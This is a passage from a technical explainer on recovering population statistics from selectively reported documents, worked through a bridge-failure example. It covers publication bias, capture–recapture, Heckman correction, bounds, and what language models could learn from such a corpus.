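Label shift requires P(age | failure) to be the same in the corpus and the world, which the diagram implies when only failure affects S. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), the proportions are identifiable if the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, it is invertible exactly when failed and sound bridges differ in how likely they are to be old. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it, as happens here.

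If the register also lists each bridge's length, material and traffic, an analyst can improve the estimate by training a classifier on the documents to combine all the attributes. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of failed bridges and 10% of sound ones. It would then flag 11.26% of the register, and p would be (0.1126 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1.8%. An error of one point would move p by 1.4 points instead of 2.8. But the estimate requires that none of the attributes affect coverage once the outcome is fixed, so each added attribute is another possible source of error.

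*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names the confusion matrix and maximum likelihood as the two state-of-the-art approaches for use with an existing classifier. For maximum likelihood, the analyst starts with a guess at p, uses it to compute each registered bridge's probability of having failed, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. This never produces a negative share, but it relies on the classifier's probabilities being reasonably accurate.

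#### Why Theorem 4 does not forbid it

When failure affects coverage, neither Theorem 2 nor the recursive procedure can get the failure rate from the ages. The register calculation gets it by solving an equation for an unknown probability, a step the procedure doesn't include. Bareinboim and Pearl had already reported in 2011 that knowing P(x) is enough to recover the risk ratio and the risk difference.

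The failure rate is still not recoverable under the formal definition, which requires a single answer in every world that fits the diagram. That includes worlds in which age makes no difference, where the equation has no unique solution. *Recovering from Selection Bias using Marginal Structure in Discrete Models* (Evans and Didelez, 2015) distinguishes this strict identifiability from generic identifiability, which allows failure in a set of worlds so small that a world picked at random would almost never be in it. The ages do identify the failure rate by the generic standard.

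Evans and Didelez caution that the exceptions may be the interesting cases, because an analyst who wants to know whether age matters at all can't assume that it does. Near-exceptions cause trouble in practice too. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, shows that the answer stays unique for any association of this kind above zero, but that the data contain less and less information about that answer as the association weakens. A valid confidence interval then has to widen without limit, and the usual intervals based on standard errors are not valid.

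"Shadow variable" in that title is the missing-data literature's term for a variable that, like age here, is recorded for every unit, is associated with the outcome, and does not itself affect whether anyone records the outcome. According to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015), a yes/no shadow variable is enough for a yes/no outcome but not for a continuous one, such as repair cost. It is also not enough for an outcome with three values. If bridges can be sound, closed or collapsed, a register that lists only "old" and "new" gives one equation for two unknowns. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows how to get bounds in such cases, and the bounds tighten as the association grows stronger.

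Bücker also reanalyses a credit-scoring study and finds that it had no usable shadow variable, because lenders had chosen borrowers by scoring the characteristics that predict default, and so those characteristics affected who entered the data. Data on bridges would have the same problem if inspectors used a risk score that included age to choose which bridges to write about. Age is a more plausible shadow variable when the writers are reporters who hear of a collapse first and look up the year of construction afterwards.

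### Causal effects

The 5% and 1% figures describe old and new bridges as they are. A ministry deciding whether to replace bridges sooner needs to know how many would fail if it left all of them in place until they were old. Causal researchers write this as P(failed | do(old)), where "do" means setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it.

In the traffic example the two differ, because old bridges are mostly on quiet roads. Traffic confounds age and failure and also affects coverage, and Bareinboim and colleagues' selection-backdoor criterion deals with both problems at once. Let Z be a set of recorded variables, some of which may be downstream of X. Z satisfies the criterion if:

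1. the variables in Z that are not downstream of X block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X (a "backdoor" path);
2. X and those same variables separate Y from the rest of Z;
3. X and Z together separate Y from S;
4. the corpus records X, Y and Z, and external data record Z.

The effect is then:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z)

The traffic diagram meets the conditions when Z contains only Traffic, because Traffic blocks the backdoor path from Age to Failure and separates Failure from S. Since 45% of all bridges are on busy roads, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 7.4% for a country with only old bridges. The same figure was wrong for the old bridges that exist. If 1.5% of new bridges on busy roads and 0.5% of those on quiet roads fail, the rate for a country with only new bridges is 0.95%. The weights are the shares of all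 bridges on busy and quiet roads, so the analyst needs a traffic census but not a table of traffic by age.

**A diagram that fails.** Suppose instead that age harms bridges only by corroding them, and that corrosion attracts coverage:

```
Age → Corrosion → Failure
          ↓
          S
```

Half of the old bridges and a tenth of the new ones are corroded, which makes 18% of all bridges. One in ten corroded bridges fails, and no uncorroded bridge does. Corrosion separates failure from S, so the third condition holds. But age affects corrosion, and age alone does not separate corrosion from failure, which violates the second condition. Using the formula anyway gives 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8% for both old and new bridges, because it applies the overall corrosion rate to both groups and so removes the only way age affects failure.

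Theorem 2 still works in this diagram. With weights that describe each age group, it gives 5% for old bridges and 1% for new ones. These are also the causal figures, because nothing confounds age and failure.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Bareinboim and colleagues give a diagram that fails it even though the effect can be recovered by other means. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that Correa and colleagues (2018) later found necessary and sufficient conditions for adjustments of this type.

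Sometimes a causal effect can be recovered without external data. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) gives an exact test for diagrams in which every common cause is recorded. The analyst deletes X from the diagram, then lists Y and every variable still upstream of Y. The effect is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if nothing on the list is upstream of S. When inspectors choose bridges by age alone, the list contains only Failure, and the effect is recoverable. In the traffic diagram, the list also contains Traffic, which affects S, so the census is needed.

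Experiments need the same repair. In the drug trial that He and colleagues describe, half of all patients are severely ill, but the trial recruits 70% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, so 70% of its participants are severely ill. If the drug cured 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the trial would show a cure rate of 52%, while the rate among all patients would be 60%. He and colleagues prove that weighting the results for each level of severity by that level's share of the population corrects this, provided that severity separates the result of the experiment from S.

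### From formulas to estimates

With one yes/no variable in C, an analyst can fill in the formula by counting. With ten variables, most cells would contain no documents. Regression gets around this by assuming that similar cells have similar outcomes. Hafer and Marx describe a method called repeated regression, which Boeken and colleagues proposed in 2023:

1. In the selected data, fit a regression that predicts Y from X and the variables in C.
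2. Use it to predict Y for every unit in the external data.
3. In the external data, regress those predictions on X.

For the old bridges in the traffic example, the first step gives 14% for busy roads and 2% for quiet ones. The second step assigns each of the 2,000 old bridges in the register the figure for its type of road, and the third averages those 2,000 figures to get 5%.

An alternative is to weight each document by the inverse of its estimated reporting rate, so documents about old bridges on busy roads count twice and those about old bridges on quiet roads count ten times. That gives (35 × 2 + 3 × 10)/(250 × 2 + 150 × 10) = 5%. A doubly robust estimator combines a regression for the outcome with a model of what is missing. Hafer and Marx report that repeated regression clearly outperformed both methods in Boeken and colleagues' tests.

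Two-step regression, which Hafer and Marx introduced in 2025, handles confounding as well as selection. Their running example is a bank that wants to estimate the effect of income on loan default but has default data only for people who received a loan. Spending and similar variables account for the bank's choice, and type of job accounts for confounding by unmeasured financial literacy. Both kinds of variable must also appear in external data collected without regard to the bank's choice, which may include the borrowers or cover entirely different people. Without confounding, two-step regression agrees with repeated regression on average but varies less from sample to sample.

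The basic version assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise, though the analyst can add curved terms. Hafer and Marx tested it on simulated and partly simulated data. For text, it would suit an outcome such as repair cost better than a yes/no outcome such as failure. A regression can also produce an estimate for a combination that no document covers, but that estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the relationship.

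Qiu and colleagues recover treatment effects by making assumptions about the shape of the distributions. They show that the effect is recoverable for a wider range of distributions if the analyst knows from external data how the background variables are distributed in the whole population.

### External data inside the corpus

A large text corpus may already contain the census an analyst needs. Web text includes census tables, lists of infrastructure, court statistics and the annual reports of inspectorates. Each document in the diagrams so far describes one bridge, but a table that counts all 10,000 bridges also includes the sound ones that nobody wrote about individually. Whether that table is in the corpus hardly depends on whether any particular bridge fell.

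The impossibility results for the corpus alone therefore apply only to the documents about individual bridges. If the corpus also includes one accurate sentence stating that 1.8% of the country's bridges failed, an analyst can pick it out and use Bayes' rule with the same 653 documents to calculate that 5% of old bridges failed. This doesn't show that a text predictor would combine the two.

The repair works only if the table and the documents describe the same thing. Several checks help:

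- **Population.** A register may leave out short or privately owned bridges. If it omitted 476 of the 8,000 new bridges, the share of old ones would rise to 21%, which is the one-point error that turned 1.8% into 4.6%.
- **Period.** If the documents cover ten years and the published rate covers one, Bayes' rule might start from 0.18% instead of 1.8% and return about 0.5% for old bridges.
- **Definitions.** Newspapers may call a closed bridge a failure when the ministry counts only collapses. Comparing counts can expose this. If the ministry lists 60 failures and the corpus documents 162, they are not counting the same events. The cut-off for "old" must match too.
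- **Units.** Some registers count spans instead of bridges, and some count failures, so a bridge that failed twice appears twice.
- **Origin.** A "national database" of collapses may be a collection of press reports, in which case it has the same selection as the corpus.
- **Quotation.** Journalists are more likely to repeat a shocking statistic than a dull one. It is safer to use the full official series than whichever figure the news quoted.

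Official records can also be selected at the source. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) examines crash data, which cover severe crashes better than minor ones. Researchers use these data to compare drivers who caused a crash with drivers who were merely involved in one. But drinking makes people drive faster, and speed makes crashes more severe and so more likely to enter the records. Dufournet and colleagues show that even the odds ratio between drinking and causing a severe crash then can't be recovered from the records. An analyst who uses such police data to correct newspaper reports should give the police data their own selection variable, with arrows from everything that affects whether the police record a crash.

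## Estimating or bounding the selection when no unselected data exist

Many subjects have no register, census or published rate that could be used to correct the documents. An analyst can still look for signs of selection in the documents themselves, or work out the range of population statistics consistent with them. Statisticians have taken the search for signs of selection furthest in research on scientific publishing, where the units are studies, the documents are papers, and a study's chance of becoming a paper depends on its result.

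### A model of scientific publishing

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, start with all the studies done on a subject, published or not. Each study estimates a true effect, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure, with some random error. The standard error is the typical size of that error, and the test statistic, z, is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally call a result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a study of a treatment with no effect would produce a z that extreme only 5% of the time.

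A study with test statistic z reaches print with probability p(z):

```
True effect → z → S
              ↑
       Standard error
```

So p(z) is a reporting rate. It combines researchers' decisions about what to write up with journals' decisions about what to accept. Among studies whose true effect is ω standard errors, the published results have the density

f(z | ω) = p(z) φ(z − ω) / E[p(Z) | ω]

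Here φ(z − ω) is the normal curve that the results of all such studies follow, and the denominator is the share of those studies that are published.

Andrews and Kasy's running example is a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. Suppose 1,000 studies test treatments that do nothing. About 50 come out significant by chance and 950 do not, so the journal publishes all 50 significant results and 95 of the others. Significant results therefore make up 34% of the published papers, compared with 5% of the studies.

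This is selection on the outcome, so by the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues the diagram alone is not enough to undo it. Andrews and Kasy get further in two ways by adding assumptions about the random error.

### Comparing originals with replications

A replication repeats a study's protocol on new subjects from the same population. If it also has the same sample size, the original and the replication are two draws from the same distribution, so swapping them should make no difference. Suppose every study ever run were replicated this way, and exactly one result was significant in 200 of the pairs. The original should be the significant one in about 100 of those pairs, and the replication in the rest.

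The journal publishes all 100 of the significant originals and 10 of the insignificant ones. A team that replicates everything in the journal therefore finds 100 pairs of one kind and 10 of the other. Only selection could have made the numbers so unequal, and their ratio, 10, is the ratio of the two publication probabilities. In general, for any two values a and b, with the original's result written first:

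f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a)

Repeating this for many pairs of values identifies p "up to scale", meaning that it gives the whole shape of p but not its height. The argument does not need normally distributed errors. When the replications have different sample sizes from the originals, Andrews and Kasy restore the symmetry by mathematically adding or removing noise, a step that assumes normality.

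The argument requires that publication depend on the original result and not on the replication. This is plausible when a team picks its studies in advance and reports every replication. It would fail for a collection of replications that journals published because the replications debunked the original results. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in the working-paper version of *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, also derive a consistency check. The ratio for a and b times the ratio for b and c must equal the ratio for a and c, and data that break this rule contradict the model.

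### Comparing small studies with large ones

Few subjects have systematic replications. The alternative is a meta-study, which collects the estimates and standard errors from many papers on one subject. This method assumes that the true effects are of the same typical size in studies with large and small standard errors. Without selection, the estimates from imprecise studies would then be distributed like those from precise studies, but with extra noise.

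Suppose every study estimates the same true effect, 1.0, and the journal has the same policy as before. Large studies with a standard error of 0.25 get z-values around 4. About 98% of them are significant, so selection hardly affects them and their average is close to the true effect. Small studies with a standard error of 1 get z-values around 1, so only 17% should be significant, but 67% of those in the journal are. Selection has raised the odds of significance from 0.205 to 2.05, so significant results must be 10 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. The same calculation gave k = 18 for the bridges, using the ministry's figure instead of the large studies.

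The assumption fails if researchers plan bigger studies when they expect smaller effects. Andrews and Kasy defend it by applying both methods to the same literatures and comparing the results.

### How strong the selection is

They used two replication projects. Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, 73 of which had suitable test statistics. The table gives the estimated chance of publication relative to that of a result significant at the 5% level.

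| Result | From replications | From standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Psychology, significant at 10% but not at 5% | 0.205 | 0.306 |
| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.009 | 0.017 |

By the replication method, significant results in economics were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones (1/0.029 is about 34). In psychology, they were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that missed the 10% level. The exact multiples are uncertain. The economics estimate of 0.029, the relative publication probability of insignificant results, has a standard error of 0.028, so a ratio of 20 would also fit the data well, but no selection would not. Camerer and colleagues also chose the most important significant finding in each economics paper to replicate, so the economics estimate combines the chance of being published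 with the chance of being chosen for replication.

A third method, which gives smaller estimates, looks for a jump in the number of published results at a significance threshold. The test statistics of all studies should follow a smooth curve, so a jump suggests selection. Andrews and Kasy found four times as many economics results just above 1.96, the 5% threshold, as just below it. In psychology, the count rose sevenfold at the 10% threshold and 2.3-fold at the 5% threshold. This method measures selection only near the threshold, and results just below it may be more likely to be published than results close to zero.

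No replications were available for the effect of minimum wages on employment, so the analysis used 1,000 estimates from 37 studies collected by Wolfson and Belman (2015), including working papers. Results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to appear as insignificant ones. Correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect, from 0.041 to 0.018. It is unclear whether authors and journals also disfavour significant job gains, because that estimate ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 depending on the statistical specification. The working paper also covers studies of mass deworming, where selection may run the other way. These studies seemed more likely to enter a meta-study when they found no significant effect on children's weight, though the estimate was noisy enough to be consistent with no selection.

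A low replication rate does not prove selection. Andrews and Kasy calculate that, even if journals published everything, the share of significant results that replicate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if every true effect is zero, to nearly 100%, if all are large. In psychology, 43 of the 73 pairs had a significant original and an insignificant replication, compared with 8 of 18 in economics. Andrews and Kasy's fitted model puts the average true effect at 0.41 standard errors in psychology and 0.81 in economics, so smaller effects, rather than more selective publication, may explain the difference.

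Their basic model also fails if researchers run two analyses and always report the more significant one, because publication then depends on the true effect as well as on z. Their extended method covers such cases, and tests on their data did not reject the basic model. Corrections of this kind do not fix flaws in a study's design.

These methods work because a study's result is a noisy measurement, which someone can repeat or compare with a more precise one. They would work for bridges if writers chose which bridges to cover by their inspection scores and an engineer could inspect those bridges again, but not if writers chose bridges that collapsed, because a collapse cannot be repeated.

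### What a relative rate can correct

Multiplying every publication probability by the same number leaves the distribution of published results unchanged, because the number cancels from the numerator and denominator of f(z | ω). The scale of these probabilities therefore does not affect how far a published estimate is likely to exceed the truth.

Andrews and Kasy correct an estimate by finding the true effect for which the published result would be the median of all published results. For the journal that prints one in ten insignificant results, this method corrects a published z of 2.2 to an effect of about 1.1 standard errors. The correction would be the same if the journal published half as many papers of each kind. In the economics experiments, the correction widens or shifts the 95% confidence intervals so that 12 of the 18 include zero, compared with 2 originally. In psychology, 45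 of the 73 corrected intervals include zero, compared with 11 originally.

Counting the unpublished studies requires the actual publication probabilities, not just their ratio. Suppose an archive holds 90 significant results and 10 insignificant ones. If the publication probabilities are 1 and 0.1, researchers ran 90 + 100 = 190 studies. If they are 0.5 and 0.05, researchers ran 380, and the archive looks the same. The ratio establishes only a minimum of 190, since no probability can exceed 1. Similarly, knowing that k is 18 lets us correct the 48.6% failure rate among documented old bridges to 5%, but not work out how many bridges the country has. A registry in which researchers announce their studies beforehand could supply the missing probabilities, because it shows how many studies never led to a paper.

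### Counting with two overlapping sources

When two sources cover the same kind of event, their overlap contains information about what both missed. Suppose a newspaper archive covers 90 of the 180 bridge failures and an engineering magazine covers 108, and 54 failures appear in both. The newspaper has half of the magazine's failures (54 of 108). If the two choose their failures independently, it should also have half of all failures. It has 90, so the total is 180:

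total = 90 × 108 / 54 = 180

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula for the number of missing cases, which multiplies the number found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. Here that gives 36 × 54 / 54 = 36 missing failures, which with the 144 known ones again makes 180.

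The two sources are unlikely to be independent if both favor dramatic failures. Suppose half of the failures are dramatic. The newspaper covers 80% of the dramatic ones and 20% of the quiet ones, and the magazine covers 90% and 30%. They still cover 90 and 108 failures, but now share about 70, so the estimate drops to about 138. If the documents show which failures were dramatic, applying the formula to each kind separately gives the correct count of 90 for each. If the sources avoid each other's stories, the estimate is too high.

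Iraq War records show how strong the shared preference can be. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, took a random sample of fatal incidents from leaked American military logs and looked for them in a tally compiled mainly from press reports. They found likely matches for 94.1% of the incidents that killed at least 20 people but only 17.4% of those that killed one. Iraq Body Count, the group that keeps the tally, likewise found in *Iraq War Logs* (2010) that most of the deaths new to it came from incidents with one to three victims. A single calculation for incidents of every size would therefore badly undercount the small ones.

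Dependence between sources has a limited effect when one source is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a database that the *Guardian* newspaper built from news reports. The Counted had 1,086 deaths that met the official definition, the official system had classified 523 deaths as caused by police, and 487 deaths were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 1,166 deaths, of which The Counted had 93% and the official system had 45%.

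Both lists depend partly on what police departments disclose, so both could miss a death that the police concealed. Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of this by assuming the strongest dependence that an earlier study had reported between comparable lists of killings in Syria. The estimated number of deaths on neither list rose from 44 to about 111, but the estimated total rose only to 1,233.

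Matching errors also bias the estimate. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in Yemen, explains that failing to recognise the same person on two lists makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while matching two different people has the opposite effect. Both mistakes were likely because many Yemenis share the same names. In text, a match may be missed when two articles about the same collapse use different names for the bridge.

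#### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. The known deaths fall into seven groups according to which lists they appear on, such as "on the first and third only". *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* describes fitting models to the sizes of these groups and using them to predict the size of an eighth group, the deaths on no list. The models can include dependence between pairs of lists, but linking the seven groups to the eighth still requires an assumption, usually that the three lists have no joint dependence beyond that between pairs.

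Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used hospital lists, an online survey by the health ministry and obituaries on social media. They averaged over several models of the dependence between the lists and estimated 64,260 deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, point out that the ministry had produced two of the three lists, and that the intervals from the individual plausible models together spanned 47,457 to 88,332.

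Spagat and colleagues checked the capture–recapture method against a household survey. Their team asked 2,000 households what had happened to each person who lived there before the war, and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025. The ministry's count for that period was 34.7% lower. By their calculation, the ministry's count for the earlier period had been 39.1% below the capture–recapture estimate. Interviewers could not enter the north or Rafah, so they relied on people displaced from there. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave similar estimates of the undercount.

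Capture–recapture cannot count events that no source would ever cover. It also needs sources that do not copy from each other, which rules out much of the web. The researchers in Bohol merged two official registers that had exchanged information, then compared the result with church records. Similarly, an analyst could treat all outlets that print the same agency's reports as one source.

### Heckman's correction

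Economists face selection when they study wages, because people without jobs have no wage to record. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the selection as a variable missing from the regression, and used the idea to re-estimate a model of women's labour supply. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) sets out the two equations behind it. One predicts the outcome Y from variables x. The other says that a unit enters the data when a score, based on variables w plus random noise, is above zero. If the noise in the two equations follows a joint normal distribution, then among the selected units:

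average of Y = xβ + ρσλ(wγ)

The term xβ is the average for the whole population. The rest is the selection bias, where σ is the spread of Y around its average and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of noise. The function λ depends only on the reporting rate and grows as that rate falls, because a unit that was reported despite being unlikely to be must have had something unusual about it.

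Suppose reporters are more likely to cover a bridge repair when it is costly. They cover half of the repairs in towns with a newspaper office and 2.3% of those elsewhere, so λ is 0.80 and 2.37 respectively. The average reported cost is $1.16 million in towns with an office and $1.47 million in the others. If the office has no effect on actual costs, the gap must come from selection. Dividing the gap by the difference in λ gives ρσ = 0.31/1.57, or about $0.2 million. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.80 from 1.16 gives a true average of about $1.0 million, and the same calculation for the other towns gives the same figure.

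Heckman's procedure first estimates every unit's reporting rate from w, then adds λ to the regression for Y. The first step requires a list of all repairs, reported or not, with their locations. A text corpus doesn't provide this list, so the analyst needs a register of repairs, though it need not include costs.

Three assumptions carry the result:

- **The equations are linear.** *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) is one of several attempts to relax this.
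- **The noise is jointly normal, with the same strength of selection for everyone.** Estimates can change a good deal when this is wrong. Researchers usually blame the normal curve, but Bastos and Barreto-Souza (2020), in *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters*, show that the fault may lie in holding the strength of selection constant.
- **Some variable affects reporting but not the outcome.** The newspaper office had this role. Without such a variable the formula can still produce an answer, but the answer rests on the exact curve of λ, and so on normality.

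The 2025 paper says that finding an excluded variable is often infeasible. It cites Honoré and Hu, who showed that without an excluded variable or an assumption of normality, the data generally determine only a range of values for β. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) obtains a single value without either, but only by restricting the model in other ways.

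Yes/no outcomes such as failure are harder. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) explains that the data then supply two probabilities, the share of units that enter the data and the share of those that have the outcome. There are three unknowns, because the analyst also needs the dependence between outcome and selection. Comparing towns with and without a newspaper office could resolve this only if the office had no effect on failures and the dependence were the same in both groups of towns.

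### Bounds

An analyst who finds none of these assumptions credible can report a range. Suppose we know that the country has 10,000 bridges and that the 653 documents are accurate. If none of the 9,347 undocumented bridges failed, the failure rate is 162/10,000, or 1.6%. If all of them failed, the rate is 9,509/10,000, or 95.1%. The range is 93.5 percentage points wide, which equals the share of bridges that are undocumented.

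The weak assumption that writers are at least as likely to cover a failed bridge as a sound one removes most of that range, because the true failure rate then cannot exceed the corpus rate of 24.8%. Assuming a range for the reporting ratio k narrows the bounds further. If k is between 10 and 30, dividing the corpus odds for old bridges, 0.947, by k and converting the result to a rate gives a failure rate between 3.1% and 8.7%.

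| What the analyst accepts | All bridges | Old bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bridges of each age | 1.6% to 95.1% | 4.5% to 95.3% |
| The same, and k is at least 1 | 1.6% to 24.8% | 4.5% to 48.6% |
| k between 10 and 30, number of bridges unknown | 1.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% to 8.7% |
| k between 10 and 30, number of bridges known | 1.6% to 3.2% | 4.5% to 8.7% |

The last row is narrower because the number of bridges limits k. At least 162 bridges failed, so at most 9,838 are sound, and writers covered at least 5% of those. They can't have covered more than 100% of the failures, so k is at most about 20.

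Borrowing a range for k from another field is risky because the ratio can vary widely. In the literatures that Andrews and Kasy studied, the corresponding ratio was about 3 for minimum wages and over 30 for economics experiments. If k could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the upper limit for old bridges would be 24%. It may be more useful to calculate how large k would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For example, the claim that more than 2% of old bridges fail holds for any k below 46.

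Comparisons between groups must allow for different reporting ratios. If k can take any value from 10 to 30 separately for old and new bridges, the ratio between the two k's can range from 1/3 to 3. The true odds ratio then lies between 5.21/3 and 5.21 × 3, or 1.7 and 15.6. Old bridges are riskier throughout that range, but how much riskier remains very uncertain.

### Why a bigger corpus does not help

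More documents of the same kind would leave the reporting-ratio bounds where they are. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that explains why size is such a poor substitute for random selection. For any variable, and any way of selecting n units out of N:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the variable and being in the data. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The share of the population in the data is f = n/N, and σ is the variable's standard deviation. The identity follows from algebra and assumes only that the recorded values are right. The left-hand side equals the covariance between the variable and S, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of S, which is √(f(1 − f)), and substituting it gives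 the right-hand side.

For failure among the bridges, ρ is 0.457, f is 0.0653 and σ is 0.133, so √((1−f)/f) is 3.78. The product 0.457 × 3.78 × 0.133 is 0.23, which is the gap between 24.8% and 1.8%. All three factors would be the same with a thousand times as many bridges and the same reporting rates.

Random sampling makes ρ shrink as the population grows, typically to about 1/√N. When people or editors select, ρ need not shrink. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is √(N − 1) × ρ. That is about 46 for the 10,000 bridges and about 1,450 for ten million with the same ρ. For the larger population, an analyst using the ordinary confidence interval formula would get a narrower interval around the same wrong number, and so would be more confident in it.

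In a large population, even a very small correlation makes estimates much less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400. By the same measure, the 653 documents in the bridge corpus give a less accurate failure rate than one bridge chosen at random.

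Nobody can estimate ρ from the selected data, because S equals 1 for every unit in them. Elections eventually reveal the true result, so Meng suggests using the correlations from one election as a guide to the next. A similar approach would work for text on subjects where someone later publishes a full count.

Extra documents help if they make coverage more even. Suppose writers covered half of the sound bridges instead of one in twenty. The corpus would grow to 5,072 documents and its failure rate would fall to 3.2%. Deleting nine-tenths of those documents at random would leave the rate at about 3.2%, so the improvement comes from the reporting ratio falling to 1.8 rather than from the larger number of documents.

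### The null result gap

AI systems that propose and assess scientific hypotheses draw on the published literature through their training and through searches. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a single number for how misleading that literature is, called the null result gap:

Δ = P(the corpus presents the hypothesis as successful | published) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates | published)

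For psychology, Chauhan takes the first probability to be about 0.92 and the second to be 0.36, the share of 100 studies that the Open Science Collaboration managed to replicate. That makes the gap 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are about 0.60 and 0.35, but the paper gives both terms only for psychology. Chauhan calls all three gaps order-of-magnitude estimates and says the fields are not representative because they were chosen for their well-documented replication records.

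The number is a reasonable warning against taking a published psychology finding at face value. But it measures selection poorly because both terms in its formula cover only published findings, even though Chauhan describes the gap as a comparison with the underlying space of hypotheses. In the bridge example, every document is accurate, so the corpus presents 24.8% of its bridges as failures and 24.8% of them did fail. The gap is zero, although the true failure rate is 1.8%. A journal that printed every correct positive result and no null results would also have a gap of zero, however many hypotheses had failed.

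The gap can also exaggerate how many published claims are false, because a failed replication counts as evidence against the hypothesis even though a small true effect often fails to reach significance a second time, as Andrews and Kasy's calculation shows. Comparing publication rates for different results is a better way to measure selection. Chauhan cites Franco and colleagues (2014), who found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones and 60 points more likely to be written up.

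Chauhan then multiplies the gap by factors for an AI system's search (1.4), writing (1.3) and automated review (1.2), for a combined factor of 2.18. These factors are rounded guesses based on research into related biases, not measurements of such a system. The definition requires each factor to be at least 1, so the index cannot represent a system that corrects for publication bias. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system amplifies the bias, passes it on or reduces it.

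## What a text predictor could learn from such a corpus

An analyst with a diagram and one published figure can work out from the bridge documents that 5% of old bridges fail. A text predictor has only text. Whether it could learn the same figure depends on three separate questions:

- **Does the corpus fix the statistic?** This is the question of recoverability. The 653 bridge documents alone fit any failure rate above 0% and below 100%.
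- **Does training make the model represent it?** A corpus can fix a number that a model doesn't need in order to predict the text well.
- **Does a prompt bring it out?** A model may represent a number and still produce a different one, because the prompt resembles texts in which people write something else.

The remedies differ too. If the corpus doesn't determine the number, the model needs other documents. If the model hasn't connected the documents it has, it needs different training. If the prompt is poor, rewording it is enough.

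### Worlds with the same training loss

Let P(t) be the probability that a document picked at random from the corpus reads t, and q(t) the probability that the model gives to t. Leaving aside chance variation in which documents exist, the training loss is

loss(q) = −Σ_t P(t) log q(t)

The world affects this loss only through P(t), which depends on which units have documents and on what people write about them:

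P(t) = Σ_v P(v | S = 1) P(t | v, S = 1)

Suppose bridges fail more often in one country than in another, but people there report failures less often, so that P(t) is the same in both. Every possible model then has the same loss in both countries. Since training depends only on the loss, it produces the same models in both.

For example, old bridges fail at rates of 5.0%, 9.5% and 48.6% in the three worlds used earlier. If a model trained on documents from the first world gives the failure rate as 5%, it would also have given 5% in the other two worlds, where that is wrong.

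The answer depends on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that deep networks tend towards simple fits. That tendency would not obviously help here, because the simplest account of the bridge documents assumes one reporting rate for all bridges, and under that assumption 48.6% of old bridges fail.

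A model may favour the truth only slightly, or not at all, when its training data do not favour it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give each solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59%. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Correct answers did get more probability than those produced by a different false rule, but Krestnikov could not identify why.

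Selection by outcome is more like the consistent rule than the random errors. Writers overrepresent failed bridges by the same factor throughout the corpus, so a predictor's tendency to discount noise would not remove that pattern.

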